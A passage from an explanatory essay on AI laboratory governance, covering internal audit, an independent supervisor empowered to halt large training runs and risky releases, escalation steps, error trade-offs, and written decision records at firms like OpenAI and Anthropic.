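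Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Recognising one is a serious problem at an AI laboratory, where few people outside the research teams may understand a safety test well enough to find its flaws. Delays and capture are easier to reduce if the board, rather than the chief executive, hires the head of audit and sets the team's pay.

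### Naming who can say stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that each leading AI laboratory have a supervisor who does not report to the chief executive and can halt actions on a short, public list. The list would include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

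A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit at each step. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so no laboratory could punish its own supervisors by cutting their pay.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but compare it to auditing, because the evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. They say no laboratory has yet described an outsider with the power to do so.

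One person with the power to order a stop can act faster than a committee but will make more mistakes. In the model above, a single supervisor would wrongly halt 30% of safe actions and catch 70% of dangerous ones. A committee of five that decides by majority would wrongly halt 16% and catch 84%. The proposal partly deals with this by having an emergency stop expire soon unless the independent body extends it. That seems sensible when a wrongful pause delays work by a few days and a wrongful release may be impossible to undo.

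The supervisor's main weakness is that its power would at first rest on a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country, and they think lasting oversight will need legislation. Legal power would not guarantee effective oversight either. They point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

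Some of the plan needs no contract or law. For example, an AI company could publish a list of who holds each power, who can override them and who must be told. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept important governance rules private, so outsiders would learn a good deal from even this.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that a meaningful answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. OpenAI meets part of this test. It names Zico Kolter as chair of its safety committee and gives the number of requested delays, which is two, but it has not given their dates.

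The proposal's last part is a written record of each major decision, completed before anyone acts on it. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The authors concede that theory does not prove their measures will work.

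A board could easily apply the same rule to itself. Before dismissing a chief executive or abandoning a safety policy, the directors would have to write down the strongest objection and their answer to it. If OpenAI's directors had done this in 2023, they would probably have noticed that they had not interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo. They would also have had something to show Emmett Shear when he asked for evidence.
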